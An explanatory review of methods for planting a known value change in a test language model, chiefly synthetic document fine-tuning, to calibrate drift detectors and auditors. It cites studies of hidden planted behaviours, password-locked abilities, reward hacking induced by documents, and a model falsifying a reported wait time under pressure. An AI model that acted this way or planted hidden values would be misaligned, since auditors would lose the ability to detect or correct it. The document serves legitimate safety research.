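# Methods for planting a known change of values in a test language model

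## What it means to plant a known change of values

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to act on certain values, such as honesty or respect for a user's choices. Later training can shift those values, sometimes unintentionally. Researchers look for such shifts with sets of questions whose answers a second model judges, automated auditors that question the model, and interpretability methods that examine its internal states. To test one of these tools, they can deliberately change how much weight a model gives to one value and check whether the tool detects the change. The altered copy is a *test model* (most papers use a term from biology, "model organism"). The original is its *parent model*, and the value whose weight the researchers set out to raise or lower is the *target value*.

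Researchers plant a known change because they can't count a detector's mistakes without knowing what actually changed. If an auditor examines a newly updated assistant and reports no change, perhaps nothing changed, or perhaps the auditor missed it. Asking the assistant doesn't help, because its description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan compares a drift detector to a laboratory scale, which a lab checks by weighing one object twice and then weighing a standard of known mass. For a detector, the first check is a null test, in which two samples from the same model should show a difference of zero. The second is a series of "known doses", which Kaplan made by training copies of two models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly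 harmful.

One of Kaplan's models reasons in writing before it answers. Until the harmful share passed three quarters, its answers looked just like those of a copy that had seen only correct advice. Yet its internal activations moved steadily with the dose, and so did its answers once Kaplan switched the reasoning off. A tester who knew nothing of the doses and looked only at the default answers would have passed those models. (Kaplan's drift was a side effect of bad advice, so this is evidence about detectors and says little about planting a chosen value.)

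Researchers know what they tried to plant, but not everything else the model contains. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AuditBench* that their parent model had quirks of its own, so an auditor may report a real problem that nobody planted. It is then hard to say whether the auditor succeeded, which is one reason to run every test on the parent model too.

### Values, beliefs, habits and roles

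In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) start from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. To make this measurable, they define a scenario as a description $d$ and two possible actions, $A = \{a_1, a_2\}$. A value $v$ is a function that picks one of the two, $v(d, A) \in A$, and two values conflict when $v_1(d, A) \neq v_2(d, A)$. A model that must act in such a conflict chooses the action that one of the values picks. Averaging its choices over many scenarios gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much weight it puts on a value, regardless of whether the model cares about anything.

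For example, a copy of an assistant might be meant to give animal welfare more weight than its parent does. A catering manager asks each model to choose between a supplier of cheap eggs from caged hens and a supplier of free-range eggs that would push the event slightly over budget. Here animal welfare conflicts with deference to the client's budget. If the parent picks the welfare option in 30 of 100 such conflicts and the copy picks it in 60, the planted change has taken hold by this measure.

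The example is close to real work. One of the hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted is a strong concern for animals that leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports on using synthetic documents to make a model more compassionate towards animals. The parent's starting point matters a good deal. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), two unaltered models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, already sided with the animals on 48 of 50 benchmark items, and most of the training runs on Llama lowered its score. A test like that could barely show a planted increase, so the conflicts have to be hard enough that the parent often decides against the animals.

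A tester can derive such conflicts from a theory of values, as *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) does with Shalom Schwartz's. Schwartz places ten basic values on a circle, with compatible ones side by side and opposed ones, such as power and universalism, across from each other. The circle gives twelve opposed pairs, so the tester doesn't have to guess which values compete.

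A change of belief can look like a change of value. If training convinced the copy that caged hens suffer far more than its parent assumed, it might choose free-range eggs more often while weighing suffering against money exactly as before. Stating in the scenario how much the hens suffer would help to separate the two. The distinction matters because much of the evidence on planting methods comes from experiments that planted facts rather than values. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Even "belief" is a loose word for what such training produces. According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could check. Their values are probably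 no more clear-cut.

Unlike a value, a habit ties a response to a cue without any weighing. For example, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. A copy that adds a line about hens to every omelette recipe but still recommends caged eggs has picked up a similar habit. It may be impossible to tell a habit from a value using the training data alone, since any set of examples fits several values and many habits. Researchers at Anthropic first trained two models on different specifications of the reasons behind a set of cheese preferences, then gave both models identical demonstrations of those preferences. The two models went on to show different values on unseen items and in distant domains such as art and transportation. A test for a planted value therefore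 has to cover situations outside the training examples.

A model can also play a role on instruction, without any change in its values. Developers can place a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, ahead of a conversation, and a parent model whose system prompt demands concern for animals may answer much as the trained copy does. The difference shows under pressure. Slocum and colleagues found that models with a false fact in their prompt used it readily in practical tasks, but often dropped it when a second model argued against it. Models that had trained on documents about the fact mostly kept it. (Again, this result is about facts rather than values.) A role and a value can be hard to separate. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained their models to act as a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4, and supplied that name in the system prompt during the audits.

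### Weights and activations

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, and *fine-tuning* continues it on a smaller, chosen set. With conversations, researchers usually count only the assistant's tokens in the loss, so the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions.

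Most test models in this literature are made with a *LoRA adapter*, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Training leaves the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adjusts only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 (the rank that Sheshadri and colleagues used) holds about 3% as many numbers as the original. Removing the adapter restores the parent model exactly.

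A model's weights are the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes from a particular input, and they last only as long as that computation. At each layer, every token position has a vector, the *residual stream*, which the layer reads from and writes to. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the running representation that the model uses to choose the next token. Editing this vector during the computation therefore changes the output without changing any weights.

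### Four ways to make the change

In *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), researchers train a model on machine-written articles, reports and posts as if they were more pretraining text. These documents treat a chosen claim as true, for example that the model puts animal welfare ahead of small savings.

*Demonstration fine-tuning* trains the model on conversations in which the assistant already behaves as the researchers want, changing the weights to make the demonstrated answers more likely. A closely related method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and changes the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

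In *prompted-teacher distillation*, a teacher model answers under a system prompt that instructs it to value animal welfare more. A student model then learns to give the same answers without the prompt, which moves the instruction's effect into the student's weights.

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Researchers start with a vector $v$, typically the average activation on answers that follow the value minus the average on answers that violate it. They add this vector to the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

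With steering, then, the test model exists only while someone is adding the vector. Set $\alpha$ to zero and the parent is back.

The names used in the literature don't match these divisions neatly. The most confusing is "transcript distillation". Sheshadri and colleagues use it for training on conversations that a version of Claude Sonnet wrote under a prompt describing the wanted behaviour, which is a form of prompted-teacher distillation. Szablewski and colleagues use it for any supervised training on demonstrations, whether the answers come from an existing dataset, a synthetic pipeline or a prompted teacher. Two results for "transcript distillation" may therefore concern different methods.

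The confusion arises because distillation can be done in two ways. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described "context distillation" as training a model to match the whole probability distribution it would produce with the prompt in place. A student can also train on only the tokens the teacher sampled, and *RoDeL* (2026) lists both methods as common choices. The sampled-token method uses the same loss as demonstration fine-tuning and differs only in where the text comes from. When a paper reports transcript distillation, it is therefore worth checking who wrote the transcripts and under what instructions.

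### Three senses of realism

Researchers who want a "realistic" test model may have any of three things in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

The training may be realistic, meaning that ordinary training could have produced the change in the same way. Most test models are less realistic because their makers take a finished assistant and briefly train it further on a single topic. Szablewski and colleagues instead reran the preference-training stage of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, after modifying part of the data to fit the planted behaviour. They aimed to approximate what the data would have looked like if it had been consistent with that behaviour from the start.

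The planted behaviour may be realistic, meaning that the model otherwise acts like its parent. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) requires this of a valid test model, which should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce prose and activations without obvious marks of the training. Many published test models would fail this requirement if the criticism in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* is right.

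Finally, the representation may be realistic, meaning that the model encodes the planted change internally as it would encode one it had acquired naturally. Slocum and colleagues tested this for facts with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether a statement is true or false. Facts planted through synthetic documents often looked like genuine knowledge, while claims that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, remained distinguishable. Cloud and Slocum's *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) reports that planted facts can also be unrealistically prominent. When colleagues decoded the middle layers of a model with planted false facts into words, the facts were always present, even before anyone had asked a relevant question. Mixing generic text into the training made them less prominent.

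Wang and colleagues test whether the planted behaviour leaks into activations on unrelated text. This is separate from testing whether the model encodes its new value naturally, and a model could pass the first test but fail the second. For values, there is also no good standard for comparison yet. A planted fact can be compared with thousands of true statements that the model learned in pretraining. The matching comparison for animal welfare would need models whose concern for animals had risen by accident. Someone would first have to establish that it had risen, which is what the detectors are meant to do.

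How much this matters depends on what the test model is for. Ward's *Three types of model organism* divides such models into worst-case, natural and constructed. *Worst-case* models make a problem as hard as possible to stress a safety technique, such as a model that hides an ability until it receives a password. Odd training is acceptable for these models, provided that the real problem is easier. *Natural* models come from a plausible alteration to a training pipeline and show what failures such a pipeline could produce, so realistic training is essential. *Constructed* models are optimised directly for the property of interest, in a way that no company would train a product. Researchers hope to learn from them how a system with that property behaves, and Ward would trust the findings more if several independent construction methods led to the same behaviour.

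One commenter objected that worst-case and constructed models seem to serve the same purpose. The reply was that worst-case models are for studying safety techniques, while constructed models are for learning about the tendencies of models.

The animal-welfare copy is a constructed model, but using it to score a detector is closer to the worst-case use, where the meaning of the score depends on how hard the planted change is to find. If the planted change is harder to find than a natural shift of the same size, a detector that finds it should also find the natural shift. If it is easier, as the trace that Cloud and Slocum describe would make it, finding it shows little about whether the detector would find the natural shift, though a detector that misses it should miss the natural shift too.

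## How the strength of a planted change is measured

If a detector finds a planted change in one test model but misses one in another, the first change may have been stronger. Researchers therefore need to measure how strong each change is before they use the model in a test.

### Counting answers

To measure how strongly a habit or fact has been planted, researchers write prompts that should bring out the behaviour and unrelated prompts that shouldn't. They sample answers to both from the test model and its parent, and another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour. The *expression rate* is the share of answers to the relevant prompts that show it, and the *control rate*, which should be close to zero, is the share for the unrelated prompts.

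Szablewski and colleagues used 435 prompts on the relevant subject and 1,000 general ones, after removing any general prompts that touched on the subject. The parent model has to be tested too, because it may already show the planted behavior. One of their submarine models, a copy of OLMo 2, brought up submarines in 80.5% of its answers on military topics, but the parent did so in 20.7%, so training added about 60 points. A copy with a planted preference for Italian food showed it in 11.5% of its answers about food, against 3.0% for the parent, a gain of only 8.5 points.

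Sampling error matters for gains this small. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers shows the behaviour, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A rate of 30% on 435 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 435} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 34%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts. If the two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between their rates is $\sqrt{SE_{\text{test}}^2 + SE_{\text{parent}}^2}$, about 1.7 points for the Italian-food copy. The formula for a single rate fails near zero. If none of 1,000 control answers shows the behaviour, it gives a standard error of zero, although a true control rate of 0.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

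Training adds variation that this error doesn't cover. Szablewski and colleagues trained three copies on the same false facts about cakes, using DPO with general data mixed in and changing only the order of the examples. The copies scored 29.7%, 24.1% and 23.0%. Most of the other methods varied less, but a single copy is still weak evidence about a method.

### Checking the judge

Any mistake by the judge goes straight into the rate, so researchers first try the judge on answers whose correct labels they know. For each planted behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues used 500 examples on the relevant subject and 500 controls. Their judge was right 99.2% of the time on the cake facts but only 88.6% of the time on the preference for Italian food. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa takes out:

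$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With chance agreement at one half, 0.886 becomes a kappa of 0.77. The cake facts and the submarines both scored 0.97. Szablewski and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the subjectivity of preferences, and a judge of values will probably have the same trouble.

A known error rate can be corrected for. Let $q_1$ be the share of answers with the behaviour that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of answers without it that the judge correctly rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then estimates the true rate from the observed rate $\hat{p}$ as

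$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose both shares are 0.9, and the judge's raw rates are 30% for the test model and 14% for the parent. The corrected rates are 25% and 5%, so the better estimate of the gain is 20 points, compared with 16 from the raw rates. Subtracting the raw rates cancels the judge's false alarms, but the result is still too small because the gain is multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.8 here.

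All this assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies unequal error rates as the key risk in sharing one calibration across models. For example, a test model might express concern for animals in stock phrases from its training documents, which a judge could spot more easily than the parent's wording. Calibrating on labelled answers from both models would be safer.

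### Scoring a shift in a value

A value is harder to measure by counting, because an answer can mention the welfare of hens and still recommend caged eggs. Liu and colleagues instead score a model's choices in value conflicts, which they generate with an automated pipeline called *ConflictScope*. They start with a list of values and short definitions, and remove pairs whose definitions are too similar to conflict. A language model then writes scenarios for each remaining pair, with one action for each value. A list of 66 values gave 2,029 usable pairs and, after quality checks, 11,188 scenarios.

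In each scenario, one model plays the user, the model under test replies freely, and a judge scores how closely the reply follows the value in question. In one scenario, a gardener facing a frost warning demands a yes or no on whether to prune the roses today. A confident answer gives the gardener what they asked for but leaves out real uncertainty.

Generated prompts also need checking. Liu and colleagues found 1,240 user messages that were faulty because a model had refused to write an essay or other document the scenario called for. They repaired 952 and dropped the rest.

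If the parent's average score over the scenarios that involve a value is $a$ and the test model's is $a'$, the *normalised shift score* is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 covers 0.30 of the 0.60 that remained below 1, so it scores 0.5. A fall from 0.40 to 0.20 loses half of the original 0.40, so it scores −0.5. The animal-welfare copy that went from 30 to 60 welfare choices in 100 would score 0.43. For comparison, when Liu and colleagues trained models on single values, the average shift towards the trained value was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the parent and the training method.

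The formula has two branches because an earlier version, which always divided by $1 - a$, could give large negative scores when alignment fell. A parent with an alignment of 0.95 whose copy dropped to 0.45 would have scored −10. In one set of Qwen models, the lowest score was −6.20 under the old formula and −0.79 under the new one.

Normalising hides the starting point. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also scores 0.5, although it is a change of five points rather than thirty. If the test model's alignment is off by two points, the score moves by about 0.03 for the thirty-point rise and by 0.2 for the five-point rise. It makes sense to report $a$ and $a'$ next to the score.

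### Stated values, choices and conduct

A tester can ask a model which of two values matters more, present it with a dilemma, or give it a job in which the values happen to conflict. These methods often give different results. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 requests for advice drawn from Reddit. The values the models reported correlated only weakly (0.3) with the values reflected in their choices. The correlation for humans was only slightly higher, at 0.4.

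Some of this disagreement comes from the format of the test. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because forced choice had recorded indifference as preference. When the dilemmas also allowed those answers, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because they seldom chose a side.

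Training to plant a value could turn the parent model's "it depends" into a firm choice without reversing any preference. A forced-choice test can't distinguish that from a real reversal, so testers should also let each model decline to choose and record how often it does.

Format doesn't explain everything, though. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Instruct the same scenarios twice, once asking what a person should do and once putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works in hospital administration. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a figure below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across all the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action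 it had judged wrong in one out of five.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Each scenario had a matching version without the pressure, where the gap between the model's judgement and its action was smaller. A system prompt ordering the wrong action also confirmed that the test could detect a gap. The comparison is still uneven, because the model reasoned before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. Letting it reason about the stakes before acting moved its choices back towards its judgement.

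The gap also depended on training. Meta's assistant and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, were both trained from the same Llama-3.1 weights, but Reblitz-Richardson found a gap only in Meta's assistant. A method of planting values might likewise change what a model says more than what it does, or the reverse.

One weakness of dilemmas is that a model may recognise them. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a benchmark question from a traveller choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek v3 called this a common dilemma for tourists and inferred that the user wanted ethical guidance. The newsletter argues that the two options appear together almost exclusively in writing by animal advocates, so a model can complete a familiar pattern without any general concern for animals. It recommends placing the conflict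 inside a longer conversation or task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research that found a similar effect in people, whose answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their real behaviour when the problems gave less context.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built 4,335 tasks that each put two values in conflict without stating the conflict. A judge scores everything the model does during the task, using a rubric based on two reference solutions, one for each value. The same items gave different value profiles when presented as multiple-choice questions than when presented as tasks. Profiles also changed with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, so a test model and its parent have to run in the same harness. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures conduct more simply, by making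 20 models carry out whichever task they choose.

These tests support different conclusions about the animal-welfare copy. Asking it what it values shows whether training changed how it describes itself, which matters for an auditor that interviews the model. Having it choose between two egg suppliers measures how it weighs welfare against cost, and a tester can easily vary the price over hundreds of cases. To learn whether the change affects its conduct when nobody mentions hens, the tester has to give it a budget and an ordering tool and see what it buys. This last test takes the most effort and is the hardest to interpret, because a model can also order the wrong eggs through incompetence.

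### Matching strength across methods

Comparing methods for planting a change requires *matched strength*, meaning copies tuned to the same expression rate. Suppose a detector finds a planted change in a copy trained on documents, which has an expression rate of 80%, but misses it in a copy trained with DPO, which has a rate of 30%. This result is weak evidence of a difference between the methods, because a stronger change is easier to find whichever method planted it.

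Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the change across their copies by adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the amount of training data. They tuned on one set of prompts and reported rates on another, so that lucky results in tuning wouldn't affect the reported rates. For the cake facts in OLMo 2, they used 960 synthetic documents, 2,688 preference pairs or 3,584 demonstrations at a single learning rate, which gave expression rates of 23.4%, 28.5% and 30.6% respectively. Using the same number of examples for every method would have produced changes of quite different strengths.

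Even these matches are rough. Nearly all the copies came within six points of their target, which is a small margin for a rate of 80% but a large one for a rate of 11.5%. The rates for the OLMo copies that preferred Italian food ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. After subtracting the parent's 3.0%, the largest gain is nearly twice the smallest, though part of that difference is sampling error. For a weak change, it would be better to match the gain over the parent and set the tolerance in proportion to that gain.

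Control rates, meaning how often the habit appears in unrelated answers, need to match too. When Szablewski and colleagues only prompted a parent model to show a habit, the habit appeared in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers, compared with at most 1.0% for the trained copies in their main comparison. An auditor could find a habit that appears at the higher rate by chance, just by chatting with the model.

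Small leaks may also matter. The OLMo copies that learned about submarines from documents had control rates of only 1% and 2%, but a model could partly infer the habit from their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, and the researchers excluded these copies. At 2%, a batch of 120 answers would contain two or three mentions of submarines, which might be enough to reveal the habit.

### A control copy trained on neutral data

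If a test model is compared only with its parent, the detector may be responding to the fact that training took place rather than to what the training taught. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares copies trained on correct answers with copies trained on plausible wrong ones, using the same settings and amount of data. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter left a substantial trace in the activations regardless of the data. A detector that responds to this trace would score perfectly on test models but also flag every routine update.

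A third copy of the model serves as a control. It is trained by the same method and for the same number of steps, on data in the same format that does not teach the target value. Any alarm on this copy is a false alarm, so a detector works only to the extent that it flags the test model more often than the control. In Kaplan's series of doses, the copies trained entirely on correct medical advice were this kind of control.

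Neutral data takes some work to find, because ordinary conversations often involve values. Liu and colleagues wanted a neutral starting point for their preference training, so they had a language model check about 50,000 instruction examples against all 66 values. They trained on 19,748 examples that it judged irrelevant to every value.

Such a set would still differ from the animal-welfare data in subject, so a detector might pick out the animal-welfare copy because that copy had learned a lot about eggs and farms. A second control could be trained on the same purchasing questions with answers sampled from the parent model, which would keep the subject but leave out the change of values.

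### What a single rate misses

An expression rate of 30% could mean that every relevant prompt triggers the behaviour 30% of the time, or that 30% of the prompts trigger it every time. One answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but repeated sampling can, as in Reblitz-Richardson's 32 runs per scenario. An auditor can repeat almost any relevant question until the behaviour appears in the first case, but has to find a subject that triggers it in the second.

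An average can be misleading when a change is uneven. The cake-baking copies learned eight false facts, and a middling rate could mean that a few appear constantly and others never appear. A copy with a planted concern for hens might pay 5% more for free-range eggs but not 20% more. Plotting its choices against the price would show the price at which it switches, and whether training changed that price or just made its choices less consistent.

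The rate also doesn't measure how well a change holds up when someone argues against it, which Slocum and colleagues treat as part of the depth of a planted belief. Matching changes at one rate also tests a detector at only one strength. Szablewski and colleagues tuned each habit to a single level, so they couldn't isolate how strength affects detection. Training copies of a model at several levels, as Kaplan did with harmful advice, would show how weak a change a detector can still find.

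## Training on synthetic documents

Language models learn most of their factual knowledge from pretraining text, so one way to plant a claim is to train the model on new documents that treat it as true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for this that several later teams have adapted.

### From a described world to a trained model

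The pipeline starts with a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F, the description might explain what the extra heat does to the crust and how bakeries maintain their ovens. Researchers condense the description into a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles. The model then sketches ideas for each type, writes several documents from each idea, and critiques and rewrites every document.

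Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and up to ten documents per idea. Multiplied together, these allow up to 330,000 documents. Their final corpus had 164,470, or about 90 million tokens.

Wang and colleagues at first credited the rewriting step with a large gain. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. This fits what Slocum and colleagues found when they revised poor documents. Making the documents consistent with the universe context helped a lot, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether the people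 and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing.

Later pipelines add filters. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, had an editing model remove placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact. They then dropped documents that were very short or contained strings that revealed they were synthetic. They also varied how documents treated the claim, so that some stated it outright and others assumed it or mentioned it only in passing. Without deliberate variety, the writing model repeats itself. Researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their documents, so they put random names and a list of things to avoid in the prompts.

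The model then learns to predict each next token of the documents, as in pretraining. Wang and colleagues usually trained for one pass over 40,000 documents, with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the open models. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them came to 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training typically began to implant claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents kept strengthening the least plausible claims up to 40,000.

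Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked as well as synthetic documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words. Training on the assistant's words alone, as is usual with conversations, implanted the claim less effectively.

### The tag and the web text

A model trained only on documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. A model trained this way might bring up Relyvrio when asked how regulators usually assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. In a test model, such stray mentions would raise the control rate.

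They made two changes to the pipeline to reduce this. They put the same short tag $g$ in front of every synthetic document and left the tag's own tokens out of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid g, x_{<t}).$$

The sum covers only the document's tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, so the model is conditioned on the tag but not trained to produce it. Training can reduce the loss by making text about Relyvrio likely after the tag, without making such text likely everywhere.

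They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, without the tag. A model that expected Relyvrio on those pages would predict them badly, so training on them discourages the fixation. Leaving these pages untagged also makes the tag informative, since a tag in front of every training text would not distinguish any of them.

The web pages reduced stray mentions, and the tag reduced them further. Neither weakened belief in the planted claim much, even though a normal conversation doesn't contain the tag. Presumably the tag mainly affects how readily the model brings up the subject. When a user asks about Relyvrio, the documents have taught the model only one account of it.

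The final models still mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than their parent models did, so a tester can't assume that these two steps reduce the control rate to zero.

### What the documents would say about animal welfare

For the copy meant to give animal welfare more weight, the universe context would describe an assistant rather than a fact about hens. It might say that the assistant believes animal suffering matters and will recommend paying up to about 10% more to avoid a substantial amount of it. The key facts would include that the assistant suggests free-range eggs when they are slightly over budget, and that it states the price honestly and leaves the decision to the client.

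The documents could include a column in a catering magazine, a textbook chapter on purchasing and an engineer's notes on the assistant's design. In the column, a manager asks for the cheapest eggs for a breakfast of 200. The assistant suggests a supplier that charges $14 more, explains in a sentence how the choice affects the hens, and orders the cheaper eggs when the manager insists. A budget officer might complain about the same habit on a forum, which works as well as praise because it also presents the trait as real.

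These documents should contain little about hens themselves, because thousands of pages on conditions in cages could change the copy's beliefs instead of its values. A control corpus could keep the same suppliers and prices but describe an assistant that simply follows the budget.

Including the assistant's reasons in the documents also seems useful. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), earlier work found that later fine-tuning generalises better when documents link concrete behaviour to the value behind it. The documents don't need to include explicit instructions, though. The 2,500 documents used in *Alignment midtraining for animals* tied compassion to the assistant's identity without ever telling it to care about animals.

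Planting a value takes one more step than planting a fact. A model that has learned a false baking temperature can use it in any recipe, but one that has learned that a certain assistant cares about hens could describe that assistant's values perfectly and still recommend caged eggs. Its own choices change only if it applies the description to itself, including in conversations that look nothing like the documents.

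In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored but contained no examples of it. The training could make the models exploit such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. The team describes this result as preliminary. Anthropic now deliberately uses SDF in a similar way, with documents that fit the principles it has written for Claude. It reports that this step helped to reduce misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar test scenarios, as did demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

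*Social Priors* (2026) divides the beliefs researchers have planted with SDF into facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation, and claims about how AI systems behave. A planted value belongs in the last group, but the most thorough measurements are of planted facts about the world.

### How deeply a planted fact takes hold

Slocum and colleagues call a planted belief deep to the extent that it behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They test whether the model uses the belief in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the belief under scrutiny (robustness), and whether its activations represent the belief the way they represent true statements.

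They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by plausibility. The first group concerned events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The second concerned slightly earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and the last contained "egregious" claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

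The researchers compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to one object so that they link it to another, for example 450°F instead of 350°F.

The generality tests used tasks in which the planted fact mattered but nobody mentioned it. A model given the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both prompted models and SDF models used the planted facts widely, though results were again weakest for the egregious facts. The edited models mostly failed to use the planted facts. AlphaEdit needs short statements of the form "subject, relation, object", and splitting a detailed story into such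 statements loses the connections between its parts. A value such as concern for animals would probably fit that form even less well.

Facts planted by SDF were more robust than facts planted by prompting. Prompted models gave way more in arguments with a second model, when the researchers told them that they had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and when the researchers asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the planted fact. SDF models mostly kept to their facts, and in arguments they often tried to persuade the other model. In a version of Qwen3-32B with planted facts, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer made almost no difference to how well the facts held.

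An SDF model may only be pretending to believe the false fact it was trained on. One test compared SDF models with an ordinary model told to pretend that a false fact was true. The ordinary model did well on simple questions but poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models did better under that instruction, which suggests they were not just pretending.

The first test of internal representation used a standard probe trained on unrelated true and false statements. The probe usually classified the planted falsehoods as true and the real facts as false, but it did the same with prompted models, which abandoned those claims when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of belief.

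In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 unplanted facts, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic material. It picked out most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

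Even a successful probe may have detected signs of something unusual rather than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does. When writing documents for a test model, it is therefore better not to present the target value as remarkable.

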